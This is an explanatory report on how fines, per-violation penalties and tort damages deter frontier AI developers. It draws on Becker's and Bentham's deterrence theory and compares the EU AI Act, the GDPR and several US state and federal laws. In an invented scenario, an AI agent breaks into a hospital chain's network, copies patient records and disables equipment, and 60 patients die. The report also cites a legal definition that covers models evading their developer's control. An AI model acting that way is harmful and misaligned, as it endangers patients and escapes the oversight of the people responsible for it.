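# Penalties for catastrophic AI violations under overlapping legal regimes

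## How a penalty is supposed to deter

Penalties for catastrophic AI violations are the fines, damages and orders that a company faces when it breaks a safety duty and a disaster follows, or could have followed. The companies concerned are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. General law has always applied to them, including consumer protection law and tort law, which lets victims sue for compensation. Legislators in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have now added statutes written for AI. Each body of law is a regime with its own duties, enforcer and penalties, and a single failure can fall under several at once.

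Penalties for AI catastrophes are meant mainly to make developers careful beforehand, since paying after a disaster does little for the people it killed. Economists have a standard theory of when penalties deter. Jeremy Bentham set out its core in 1789 and Gary Becker revived it in 1968, both with ordinary offences in mind. The theory is harder to apply to AI catastrophes because they would be rare and enormous. It is an open question whether a turnover-based fine, which is capped at a percentage of a company's worldwide annual revenue, can deter such a failure, and whether several regimes deter better than one.

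### What counts as catastrophic

The American state laws share a definition of "catastrophic risk". California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human supervision; or evading the control of its developer or user.

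The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same wording. The Illinois definition is virtually identical, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The EU's AI Act has a looser concept, "systemic risk", which the European Commission's *Article 3* page ties to the most capable general-purpose models. It covers risks that have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, where the effects can spread at scale. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage, so a risk can be systemic under EU law well before it is catastrophic under California law. The same article defines risk as the probability of harm combined with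 its severity. Economists multiply the two and call the result expected harm.

A catastrophic violation is a breach of a safety duty that causes harm on the scale described in the state definitions, or materially raises the chance of such harm. The breach and the disaster are separate events, so a developer could skip an important safety test for years without anything going wrong.

### The firm's choice

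Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), a reprint of the 1968 essay, assumes that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. Becker saw no need for a special theory of the criminal mind because he thought offenders have the same motives as other people but different costs and benefits. The assumption probably fits companies better than burglars, since companies employ people to calculate expected gains and losses.

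The arithmetic needs three symbols. Let *g* be what the firm gains by violating. For an AI developer this is usually the cost of a precaution it does not buy, or the value of releasing a model some weeks earlier. Let *f* be the penalty in money. Let *p* be the detection probability, the chance that a violation is not only discovered but also proved and punished. A firm that violates ends up with *g* − *f* if the authorities succeed and keeps all of *g* if they fail. On average it has

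*p*(*g* − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*g* = *g* − *pf*

A firm that complies gains nothing and pays nothing. If it cares only about averages (economists call such a firm risk-neutral), it therefore complies when

*pf* > *g*

The expected penalty is *pf*, the probability of being fined multiplied by the size of the fine. Suppose a firm saves $10 million by skipping a test, and the regulator has a one in four chance of proving the violation. A $30 million fine is three times the saving, but the expected penalty is $7.5 million, so the firm skips the test. A $50 million fine raises the expected penalty to $12.5 million, so the firm runs the test.

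A risk-neutral firm responds only to the probability of detection multiplied by the fine. Becker concluded that the state could halve the detection probability and double the fine without changing the firm's behavior, and so save money on investigators. By this reasoning, the cheapest policy is a tiny chance of a gigantic fine. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, an encyclopedia entry surveying the theory of enforcement, list several reasons to stop short of that. One is risk aversion, since some parties dislike a small chance of ruin more than its average cost. Another is marginal deterrence, since a firm that has already incurred the maximum fine for a minor breach has no further reason to avoid a major one. A third is fairness, since most people object to a ruinous fine for a small offence.

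The evidence available to Becker also suggests that the probability of conviction and the severity of punishment are not interchangeable. Smigel and Ehrlich, whose work Becker cites, had estimated how seven kinds of felony responded to each factor across American states. Both factors reduced crime, and the probability of conviction usually had the larger effect. If that held for companies, doubling a fine would not make up for halving the chance of imposing it. But these were crimes by individuals, such as robbery and car theft, so the estimates are a weak guide to how a large corporation weighs a regulatory fine.

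What enters the firm's calculation is also the probability it perceives. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a regulator can hire more investigators and see no change in behaviour until offenders notice. Wrongful punishment weakens deterrence too, which is less obvious. Suppose that a firm which complies still has a chance *e* of paying the penalty by mistake. Compliance now costs it *ef* on average, and the condition for complying becomes

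(*p* − *e*)*f* > *g*

An enforcer that fines careful and careless developers alike gives neither of them a reason to be careful.

### Matching the penalty to the harm

The model so far sets a minimum fine of *g*/*p*, above which a violation is unprofitable on average. Bentham's first rule of punishment also set a minimum, requiring that the punishment outweigh the offender's gain. To apply either rule, a regulator has to know the gain, but developers know far more than regulators about how much a precaution or a month's delay would cost them.

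The alternative is to start from the harm. Let *h* be the harm that a violation does to other people. Society is better off without the violation whenever *h* is larger than *g*. The firm, left to itself, refrains whenever *pf* is larger than *g*. The two tests give the same answer in every case if *pf* = *h*, and dividing both sides by *p* gives the rule at the centre of the theory:

*f* = *h*/*p*

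When detection is certain, the right fine equals the harm, *h*. When the authorities succeed one time in four, the right fine is four times the harm, because it must also cover the three violations that went unpunished. The regulator no longer needs to know the firm's gain, *g*, because the firm knows it and compares it with the expected fine. Polinsky and Shavell add that if imposing a fine costs the public an amount *k*, the offender should pay that as well, so the fine becomes *h*/*p* + *k*, where *p* is the probability of being fined.

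Economists call this optimal deterrence. The firm takes every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and no others, so some violations remain. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, summarises this as an optimal amount of crime, which minimises the sum of the losses from offences and the costs of fighting them. Penalties above *h*/*p* cause overdeterrence, where firms give up useful activity or buy precautions worth less than they cost. Overdeterrence is less of a concern for a breach whose harm always exceeds any possible gain, because nobody wants any such breaches to occur. Setting enforcement costs aside, Becker concludes that penalties for these breaches should be high enough to eliminate them. Bentham's rule is enough in that case. Many catastrophic violations look like this, but borderline ones do not. A disputed reading of a testing requirement may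 have done the public no harm, and an enormous fine for it could make developers cautious in ways that help nobody.

The rule leaves out the offender's size, which most modern regulators take into account. Becker argued that the best fine depends on the harm and the cost of enforcement, and not directly on the offender's income. In his model, a firm's wealth matters mainly because it limits what the state can collect. Bentham had taken the opposite view, that a fine should be a share of the offender's fortune, and turnover-based fines follow his approach.

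Estimating *h* is hard when people die. Becker noted that the official American estimates of the cost of murder counted the victims' lost earnings but not the value society places on life itself. An estimate of a catastrophe's cost with the same omission would be too low, and so would any fine based on it.

### Punishing the conduct or the harm

A conduct-based penalty falls due when a firm breaks a safety duty, whether or not harm follows. A harm-based penalty, of which tort damages are the standard case, falls due only when harm occurs. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a firm that stores chemicals in a substandard tank: the state can fine it for the tank, or wait and charge it for a spill. In principle, both work. The fine for the tank should reflect the expected harm, meaning the damage from a spill multiplied by the added chance of one, and the charge for the spill should reflect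 the actual damage, each divided by its own probability of detection. Expected harm is always smaller than the harm itself, so a conduct-based penalty can be lower for the same effect, which helps when a firm has limited assets or is risk-averse. An inspector may find a bad tank more easily than a leak at sea, but a driver who hits someone is easier to catch than one who merely speeds. Harm-based penalties are easier to set, because damage that has happened is easier to measure than a probability. This advantage is especially important for frontier AI, where there is no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate the odds. The new state laws nevertheless use conduct-based penalties. Under SB 53, in AGORA's copy, a large developer owes a civil penalty if it fails to publish a required document, misleads the public about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident or departs from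 its own published safety framework, even if nobody is harmed.

Harm-based liability comes in two forms. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, which Polinsky and Shavell call fault-based liability, it pays only if it took less care than it should have. Either rule can induce proper care, but negligence is harder for courts to apply. Under strict liability a court need only measure the harm, whereas under negligence it must also decide what proper care would have been and whether the firm took it. This is a serious difficulty for frontier models, because even specialists disagree about which safeguards are adequate. If courts judge fault unreliably, firms may overspend on precautions to avoid being wrongly found at fault. An advantage of negligence is that a careful, risk-averse firm need not fear paying for an accident it could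 not reasonably have prevented. Its main weakness is that it does not discourage careful firms from doing more of a risky activity. Careful drivers still sometimes hit people, and they hit more people the more they drive, but under negligence they do not pay for those accidents and so have no reason to drive less. Likewise, negligence gives a developer that meets the standard of care no reason to train fewer dangerous models or deploy them less widely.

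### A worked example

An invented developer makes these ideas concrete. The figures are round and describe no real company.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Annual turnover | $50 billion |
| Most the developer can pay | $100 billion |
| Cost of the precaution | $200 million a year |
| Harm from the catastrophe | $1 trillion |
| Yearly chance of catastrophe without the precaution | 1 in 1,000 |
| Yearly chance of catastrophe with the precaution | 1 in 2,000 |

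Without the precaution, the expected harm is $1 trillion divided by 1,000, or $1 billion a year. With it, the expected harm is $1 trillion divided by 2,000, or $500 million a year. The precaution therefore prevents $500 million of expected harm a year at a cost of $200 million, which leaves society $300 million ahead, so the developer should buy it. With the same probabilities, the precaution would be worth buying as long as the catastrophe caused more than $400 billion in harm.

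Whether the developer does buy it depends on what the law charges for going without. Its gain from violating is the $200 million a year that it saves. Write *c* for that cost, *q*₀ for the yearly chance of catastrophe without the precaution and *q*₁ for the chance with it. Against a conduct-based penalty *f* for each year without the precaution, the developer buys when *pf* > *c*. If the penalty comes only after a catastrophe and liability is strict, the precaution lowers the chance of paying without removing it, and the developer buys when

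(*q*₀ − *q*₁)*pf* > *c*

where *p* is now the chance that the authorities or the victims make it pay once the catastrophe has happened. Under a negligence rule that demands the precaution, a developer that buys it escapes liability altogether, and the condition is *q*₀*pf* > *c*. The $500 million of expected harm that remains each year then falls on the public. Under strict liability it is the developer's to bear, up to the limit of what it can pay.

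### Three assumptions

These calculations assume that the firm can pay the penalty. The rule *f* = *h*/*p* can produce a penalty of any size, but a firm cannot lose more than it has. In the example, the harm alone is ten times the most that the developer can pay, and dividing it by the probability of detection makes the required penalty even larger.

The deterrence model also assumes that someone finds the violation and can prove it. In theory, a larger fine *f* offsets a low probability *p* of this happening, but the regulator must know roughly what *p* is and the law must permit the larger fine. Firms' reports of their own failures can raise *p*.

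The remaining assumption is that penalties combine as lawmakers intend. The model has one enforcer and one fine, but a frontier developer faces several of each, and its choice depends on the sum of the expected penalties, *p*₁*f*₁ + *p*₂*f*₂ and so on, across every regime that applies. If each legislature set its own fine at *h*/*p* and every enforcer collected, the developer would face penalties several times as large as the harm it caused. If each enforcer held back because another had already acted, the developer might face less than any one of the statutes provides for. Legislators in California and New York wrote that the duties in their acts are cumulative with duties under other law, but neither legislature controls how a court or regulator elsewhere will respond to the same failure.

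## What one safety failure can cost a frontier developer under current law

For the same failure, Google could face fines of up to about $12 billion under the EU AI Act and up to $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. It could also owe tort damages, which have no fixed ceiling.

An invented failure shows how many regimes one event can touch. A developer publishes a safety framework that requires a cybersecurity test before each release. It skips the test for a new model, releases the model anyway and states publicly that it followed the framework. The model, working as an agent for a customer, breaks into the network of a hospital chain, copies patient records and disables equipment, and 60 patients die. The developer works out what happened and tells the authorities 30 days late. These are the main laws it would have to worry about as of December 2026:

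| Law | Enforcer | Duty | Trigger | Ceiling | Harm needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | European Commission, through its AI Office | Assess and reduce the risks of general-purpose models; cooperate with the Commission | Intentional or negligent breach | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | National data protection authorities | Handle personal data lawfully and securely | Breach of a data duty | 4% of turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher; 2% or €10 million for some duties | No |
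| EU NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity | National cybersecurity authorities | Manage cyber risks and report incidents | Breach by a company in a covered sector | At least 2% of turnover or €10 million for the most important companies | No |
| California SB 53 | State Attorney General | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report incidents | Breach by a large developer | $1 million per violation | No |
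| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | State Attorney General | Much the same as SB 53 | Breach by a large developer | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | State Attorney General | Much the same, plus an annual independent audit | Breach by a large developer | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
| California Unfair Competition Law | Attorney General and local prosecutors | Avoid unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | Any such practice | $2,500 per violation | No |
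| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act | FTC | Avoid unfair or deceptive practices | Usually the breach of an earlier order or rule | About $53,000 per violation | Not for deception; likely injury is enough for unfairness |
| Tort law | Victims and their families | Take reasonable care; sell products without defects | Injury, death or damage | None fixed | Yes |

Nearly all of these penalties are for the developer's conduct rather than the resulting harm. The developer broke several of the laws on the day it released the model, and would have done so even if the model had never affected a hospital.

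### Europe's turnover-based fines

Article 101 of the AI Act contains the largest fixed penalty written for frontier models. The European Commission's *Article 101* page, which carries the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, sets the maximum at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure is therefore the maximum only for providers with turnover below €500 million.

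To fine a provider under Article 101, the Commission has to find that it acted intentionally or negligently. It therefore cannot fine a provider for a failure that a careful developer could not have foreseen, however many people die. The article has four grounds for a fine. The first is breach of the Act's own duties, which for the most capable models include evaluating the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the model secure. The other three are withholding documents or supplying misleading ones, ignoring a measure the Commission has requested (such as restricting or withdrawing a model), and refusing access to a model for evaluation. The hospital developer could be fined on the first ground because it skipped a test and reported late. If it skipped the test deliberately, intent would be easy to prove.

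The 3% is a maximum. When setting the fine, the Commission must weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, keep the amount proportionate, and take into account any commitments the developer made under a code of practice. The developer can appeal to the Court of Justice of the European Union, but the court can raise the fine as well as reduce or cancel it.

The rules on periodic penalties, which accumulate for each day or week that a company fails to comply, are less clear. Article 101, which covers models, mentions a "periodic penalty payment" once, in the sentence on how to fix amounts, but sets no rate or maximum for one. That phrase was in the 2024 Act before the Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that Parliament adopted by 423 votes to 57, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*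 (2026). The Omnibus does provide for periodic penalties, but apparently in connection with the AI Office's oversight of AI systems, the products that companies build on models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office now has exclusive competence over systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. This includes a developer's own chatbot or agent, so the EU may be able to impose daily penalties on the hospital developer over its agent.

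Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that the Commission's direct enforcement powers became active on 2 August 2026 and that the Commission sent its first information requests, to more than 30 companies, on 1 September. An incomplete or misleading answer can itself lead to a fine of up to 3%.

Data protection law has a higher ceiling than the AI Act. Under the GDPR, a company that breaches the basic principles of data processing, which include keeping data secure, risks a fine of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. The limit is 2% for breaches of the more specific duties on security measures and on notifying authorities of a leak. The GDPR applies to a model failure only when personal data is involved, such as when an AI agent copies patient records or a thief takes users' conversations from the developer's servers. It would probably not apply to a model that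 helped somebody make a nerve agent, however many people died.

EU cybersecurity law reaches fewer developers. The NIS2 Directive applies to companies in listed sectors, such as cloud computing, so Google is more clearly covered than a company that only develops models. The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, allows fines of up to 2.5% of turnover or €15 million. It has required companies to report actively exploited flaws since September 2026, but its fines begin only in December 2027.

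### The Article 101 ceiling at two companies

Anthropic is a stand-alone developer, and details of its finances have emerged because it plans to sell shares to the public. Its revenue grew 12-fold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion, which implies just under $400 million in 2024, according to a Reuters account of the draft prospectus relayed in *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026). Fortune (2026), drawing on documents that Bloomberg had seen, reported revenue of $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and a preliminary figure of more than $11.5 billion in the second. Google belongs to Alphabet, a conglomerate that reported revenue of about $403 billion for 2025.

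| Revenue used as the base | Amount | 3% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 (implied) | $0.38 billion | $11 million, so the €15 million alternative applies |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $138 million |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | More than $16.2 billion | More than $487 million |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026, multiplied by four | $46 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Alphabet, 2025 | $403 billion | $12.1 billion |

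A decision taken in December 2026 would use 2025 as the preceding financial year, so the Commission could fine Anthropic at most about $138 million. Anthropic's revenue exceeded that in two average days of the second quarter of 2026. At that quarter's rate of revenue, 3% of a year's turnover would be ten times that maximum. Turnover also excludes a company's other resources. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, describes a plan to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before fees. The fine would be at most a quarter of one percent of that amount.

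The lag matters less if the Commission takes a long time to decide. In EU competition law, which has a similar ceiling, the preceding year is the one before the decision, not the offence. If the same reading holds for the AI Act, a decision in 2027 would use Anthropic's 2026 revenue, and the ceiling would be more than $1 billion if revenue in the second half of that year kept up the second quarter's pace. Delay would then raise the ceiling for a growing company but lower it for one whose customers leave after a disaster, when a large fine might seem most deserved.

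For the same failure, Alphabet's maximum penalty is nearly 90 times Anthropic's. Much of Alphabet's revenue comes from advertising, which does not make its models more dangerous. Becker's rule, which bases the fine on the harm, therefore cannot justify the gap, but Bentham's rule can, because a $138 million fine would hardly affect Alphabet.

The Commission might not be able to count all of Alphabet's revenue. The ceiling in Article 101 is a share of the *provider's* turnover, and the provider might be a subsidiary. In competition cases, European courts treat a parent and the subsidiaries it controls as one "undertaking" and count the whole group's turnover. The AI Act's general article on fines, Article 99, uses the word "undertaking", but Article 101 does not. The Commission would surely argue for counting the whole group's turnover, since a company could otherwise lower its ceiling by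 putting its models in a subsidiary with few sales. Alphabet's ceiling could be as high as $12.1 billion, but the figure will not be settled until a court rules.

A failure that involved personal data could also fall under the GDPR. The GDPR's maximum fine of 4% of turnover and the AI Act's 3% add up to 7%, or about $320 million for Anthropic and $28 billion for Alphabet on 2025 figures. That total assumes European authorities may impose both fines for the same acts, which is a separate legal question.

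### Three American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. The hospital developer violated SB 53 in three ways. It departed from its own framework, made a misleading statement about its compliance and missed the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident. That deadline is 15 days after discovery in most cases and 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger.

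New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Both allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the Illinois law largely tracks California's and New York's laws but adds a major requirement that large developers hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance. The law firm Greenberg Traurig lists failure to obtain that audit among the punishable violations and notes that private citizens cannot sue under the Illinois act. A missed audit is easier to prove than a departure from a developer's framework, which may be visible only inside the company.

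The state penalties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million of revenue in the preceding year, so even a leading developer can escape them altogether. Anthropic had revenue of just under $400 million in 2024 and would have been below the threshold throughout 2025, when it was already one of the leading developers and on its way to $4.6 billion. This had no practical effect because SB 53 was not yet in force. A new developer growing as fast could still be exempt for a time, and a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing could be exempt for years. The AI Act has no such gap because of the €15 million alternative.

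These amounts are tiny compared with the companies' revenue and with the expected harm. In the earlier worked example, skipping the precaution added $500 million a year in expected harm, 500 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation.

### How the American ceilings fell

State legislators first considered larger penalties. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* (2025) traces SB 53 to SB 1047, a broader bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. The final version of SB 1047 capped the penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, calculated at average cloud prices, and the penalty for a later violation at 30%. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the caps would have been at least about $10 million and $30 million. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, they would have been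 $100 million and $300 million.

Computing cost is a reasonable base for the penalty ceiling in some ways. It doesn't depend on what else the developer sells, so two companies with equally expensive models would face the same ceiling, and it is available before a new company has earned any revenue. But as training methods improve, a later model can be more capable and cost less to train, so the ceiling can be lower for a more dangerous model.

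SB 1047's penalties would have applied only if a violation caused death, injury, damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that skipped a test without consequences would have owed nothing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, covers more kinds of conduct but sets much lower penalties. It dropped both the requirement of harm and the link to computing cost, and it has a single ceiling of $1 million. A draft from that summer still allowed $10 million for the gravest violations.

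New York's maximum penalties also fell tenfold. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, matching what SB 1047 would have allowed for a $100 million model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53 and cut the maximums to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois then adopted the same lower maximums.

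*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international legislation up to June 2026 by the Washington research institute CSIS, finds the same pattern beyond penalties: the most demanding state bills failed, and modest ones close to existing industry practice became law. Legislators may have accepted low penalties in order to get any duties enacted at all. Developers had already written safety frameworks voluntarily, and a $1 million fine for departing from one is still stronger than no penalty.

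### Daily penalties in Congress

Several federal proposals would impose penalties for each day a violation continues. In September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce that could set enforceable standards. By Mills's account, the bill allows civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A violation lasting a full year could cost about $91 million, well above any single state penalty. As of early October, the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote.

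Other bills set higher maximum penalties. The FRONTIER Act would allow up to $1 million per violation per day and require annual independent audits like those in Illinois (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft, would allow up to $1 million per day, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That draft would also override state laws on AI development for three years, so a developer might face the federal penalty instead of the state ones.

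An earlier Warner bill sets a minimum penalty instead of a maximum. According to the law firm King & Spalding, a developer that failed to give the National Security Agency access for testing would pay at least $100,000 for every day the model stayed available without the agency's guidance. The Attorney General would first have to give the developer notice and seven days to comply.

Daily penalties work well for failures that a company can fix, such as an overdue report or a missing audit, because each day of delay adds to the penalty. They work less well for a sudden disaster. The Schatz-Warner penalty for releasing an untested model is $250,000 if the release counts as a single act, but $7.5 million after 30 days if the violation continues for as long as the model remains on sale.

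### Law that was there before AI

Older laws still apply to a developer that complies with the new ones. California's Unfair Competition Law lets the Attorney General and local prosecutors seek up to $2,500 for each unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. The hospital developer's claim that it had followed its framework is an obvious one to challenge, since customers may have relied on it. The total penalty can be far higher than $2,500, because prosecutors can count a very large number of violations.

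The FTC can act against the same statement as deceptive, or against the careless release as unfair if it was likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid. But it generally cannot fine a company for a first offence under its basic statute. The main exception is for companies that knowingly break a specific FTC rule. Otherwise, the FTC must first obtain an order and can seek penalties only if the company breaks it. These are currently about $53,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing breach counts separately. Penalties for breaking an order can be very large. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated a 2012 privacy order. For a developer with no earlier order, the immediate result is more likely to be years of supervision than a fine.

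The largest liability would probably come from tort law. If the families of the 60 patients won an average of $10 million each, the total of $600 million would be more than four times Anthropic's Article 101 ceiling based on 2025 revenue, before counting the hospitals' own losses. American juries can add punitive damages for reckless conduct, although the US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. Punitive damages at that limit would add $5.4 billion.

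The families may find it difficult to prove their case when an AI agent did the damage. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The developer in the hospital case could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack, that the customer had misused the agent or that the hospitals had left their systems open. AB 316 creates no new liability, and in a negligence case the families would still have to prove fault.

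The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will strengthen the position of European victims. It holds makers strictly liable for defective products, including software and AI, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces let member states set a cap of no less than €70 million on a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical defective items, but the new one contains no such option.

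### What "per violation" can mean

American penalties usually apply to each violation, so the ceiling for a whole episode depends on how many violations a court finds in it. SB 53 has no formula for counting them. The hospital case allows at least three answers. A court could treat the episode as one violation, count one for each of the three broken duties, or count each of the 30 days of late reporting separately, which makes 32. The same counts in New York and Illinois, once their laws are in force, give these totals:

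| Method of counting | California | New York | Illinois | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One violation for the whole episode | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| One for each broken duty | $3 million | $7 million | $7 million | $17 million |
| One for each broken duty, with the late report counted by the day | $32 million | $94 million | $94 million | $220 million |

The New York and Illinois columns assume that the second violation in a case already carries the higher penalty of up to $3 million. If that penalty applies only after a court has punished an earlier violation, the middle row falls to $9 million and the bottom row to $96 million. Only the highest total in the table exceeds the $200 million a year that the developer in the worked example saved by skipping its precaution, and only if detection is certain in all three states.

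Most violations probably should not be counted by the day. Illinois has separate daily penalties for missing certain disclosure deadlines, and the drafters of the federal bills wrote "per day" where they wanted it, which suggests that penalties without those words do not multiply daily. The most natural reading seems to be one violation per broken duty. On that count, the three states' combined penalties for Anthropic would be less than a fifth of its Article 101 ceiling.

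European law limits cumulative penalties more than American law does. When a company infringes several provisions of the GDPR through the same or linked processing, the total fine cannot exceed the maximum for the gravest infringement. Article 101 of the AI Act has no equivalent rule. A developer that neglected a safety duty and then misled investigators would give the Commission two grounds for a fine, and the article leaves open whether a single 3% ceiling covers both.

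The way courts count violations has mattered most under California's Unfair Competition Law and its companion false advertising statute. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a state appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted deceptive communications, such as brochures and instructions, and imposed $1,250 for each, half the maximum under each statute. The appeal court struck out some of these violations for lack of evidence, leaving more than 240,000. A developer's statement about safety can reach far more people than a medical brochure. If ten million Californians read it and a court counted one violation per reader, the theoretical maximum would be $25 billion, twice what the AI Act allows against Alphabet. A judge is unlikely to impose anything near that amount, because the statute directs courts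 to consider the seriousness of the misconduct and the defendant's assets. But a prosecutor who could prove that a safety claim was false would have good reason to seek the penalty of $2,500 per violation instead of the $1 million one.

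## The case that turnover-based fines can deter

Supporters of turnover-based fines argue that a fine only needs to make skipping a precaution unprofitable, which takes far less money than matching the harm of a catastrophe. In the worked example, the catastrophe does $1 trillion of harm, but the developer saves only $200 million a year by skipping the precaution. A fine of 3% of its $50 billion turnover is $1.5 billion, which is more than seven times the annual saving and equals about eleven days of turnover.

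The European Commission can also impose a fine for the omission long before any disaster. A developer that skips the precaution has about a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe over ten years, so its managers could reasonably expect never to face a penalty that depends on one. If the Commission has a 13% chance each year of proving the omission, the chance of at least one fine over the decade is about 75%.

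When fines are capped at 3% of turnover, the maximum fine also rises with a developer's revenue. A $1 million penalty, by contrast, would have fallen from about 0.26% of Anthropic's revenue in 2024 to 0.02% in 2025.

### The European reasoning

Article 101 of the AI Act requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The EU's Court of Justice set out that formula in a 1989 case against Greece over unpaid levies on maize, and legislators have since copied it into many EU laws. A fine is dissuasive if it leaves the offender worse off than compliance would have, and proportionate if it is no heavier than the gravity of the breach warrants. It is hard to set a single fixed amount that meets both tests for every company, because a sum that would ruin a start-up would barely affect Alphabet. The EU usually deals with this by basing fines on a percentage of turnover.

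The model for turnover-based fines is competition law, where the European Commission has fined companies for decades under a ceiling of 10% of worldwide turnover. *The Distortive Effects of Antitrust Fines Based on Revenue* (Bageri, Katsoulacos and Spagnolo, 2013) describes how the Commission calculates a fine for a cartel, a group of companies that secretly agree on prices. The Commission starts with up to 30% of the company's yearly sales in the affected market and takes account of how long the cartel lasted. It then adds 15% to 25% of a year's sales as a deterrent, adjusts for aggravating and mitigating facts, and cuts the total if it exceeds the ceiling. Under its 2006 guidelines, it can also raise a fine above the illegal gain if it can estimate that gain. Worldwide turnover therefore sets only the ceiling, while the starting figure depends on the sales that the offence affected. Article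 101 of the AI Act sets a ceiling but no starting figure, though nothing in it stops the Commission from writing similar guidelines for AI.

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, points to another strength that the AI Act shares with competition law. The Commission fines model developers itself, whereas the GDPR relies on national authorities in 27 countries, some of them understaffed and inconsistent. Christoph also cites the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, under which the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law's duties taking effect. Other platforms took compliance more seriously once they saw the Commission demanding information, although none of the early cases produced a fine in the first year. This is Christoph's interpretation and not a measurement, but it fits the theory that companies respond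 to the penalties they expect.

### The 13% threshold

The developer in the example buys the precaution when the expected penalty exceeds the cost, *pf* > *c*. With a fine of $1.5 billion and a cost of $200 million, the detection probability has to satisfy

*p* > 200 / 1,500 ≈ 13%

So the Commission would have to discover, prove and fine the omission slightly more often than one year in eight. That looks possible. Studies of cartels, which work hard to stay secret, mostly put the chance of detection between 10% and 33%.

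A detection probability above the 13% threshold is enough to make the developer buy the $200 million precaution, but optimal deterrence requires a higher one. Skipping the precaution adds $500 million a year in expected harm, and the expected penalty from a fine at the $1.5 billion ceiling matches that amount only if the detection probability is one in three. At 20%, the expected penalty is $300 million. The developer would then buy the $200 million precaution but not a different one that costs $400 million and prevents the same harm, although society would be $100 million better off if it did.

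### When skipping the precaution wins a launch lead

So far the developer has gained nothing but the money it saved. Safety work also takes time, and time may be worth more. Suppose that by skipping the precaution the developer releases its model ahead of a rival, and that the lead brings in $2 billion of extra profit. The gain from violating rises to $2.2 billion, and the required probability becomes

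*p* > 2,200 / 1,500 ≈ 147%

No probability exceeds 100%, so no amount of enforcement will do. A developer that knew for certain that it would pay the maximum fine would still come out $700 million ahead. Higher ceilings from other EU laws change the answer as follows:

| Ceiling | Largest fine | Probability needed without a lead | Probability needed with a $2 billion lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (AI Act) | $1.5 billion | 13% | 147% |
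| 4% (GDPR) | $2 billion | 10% | 110% |
| 6% (Digital Services Act) | $3 billion | 7% | 73% |
| 10% (competition law) | $5 billion | 4% | 44% |

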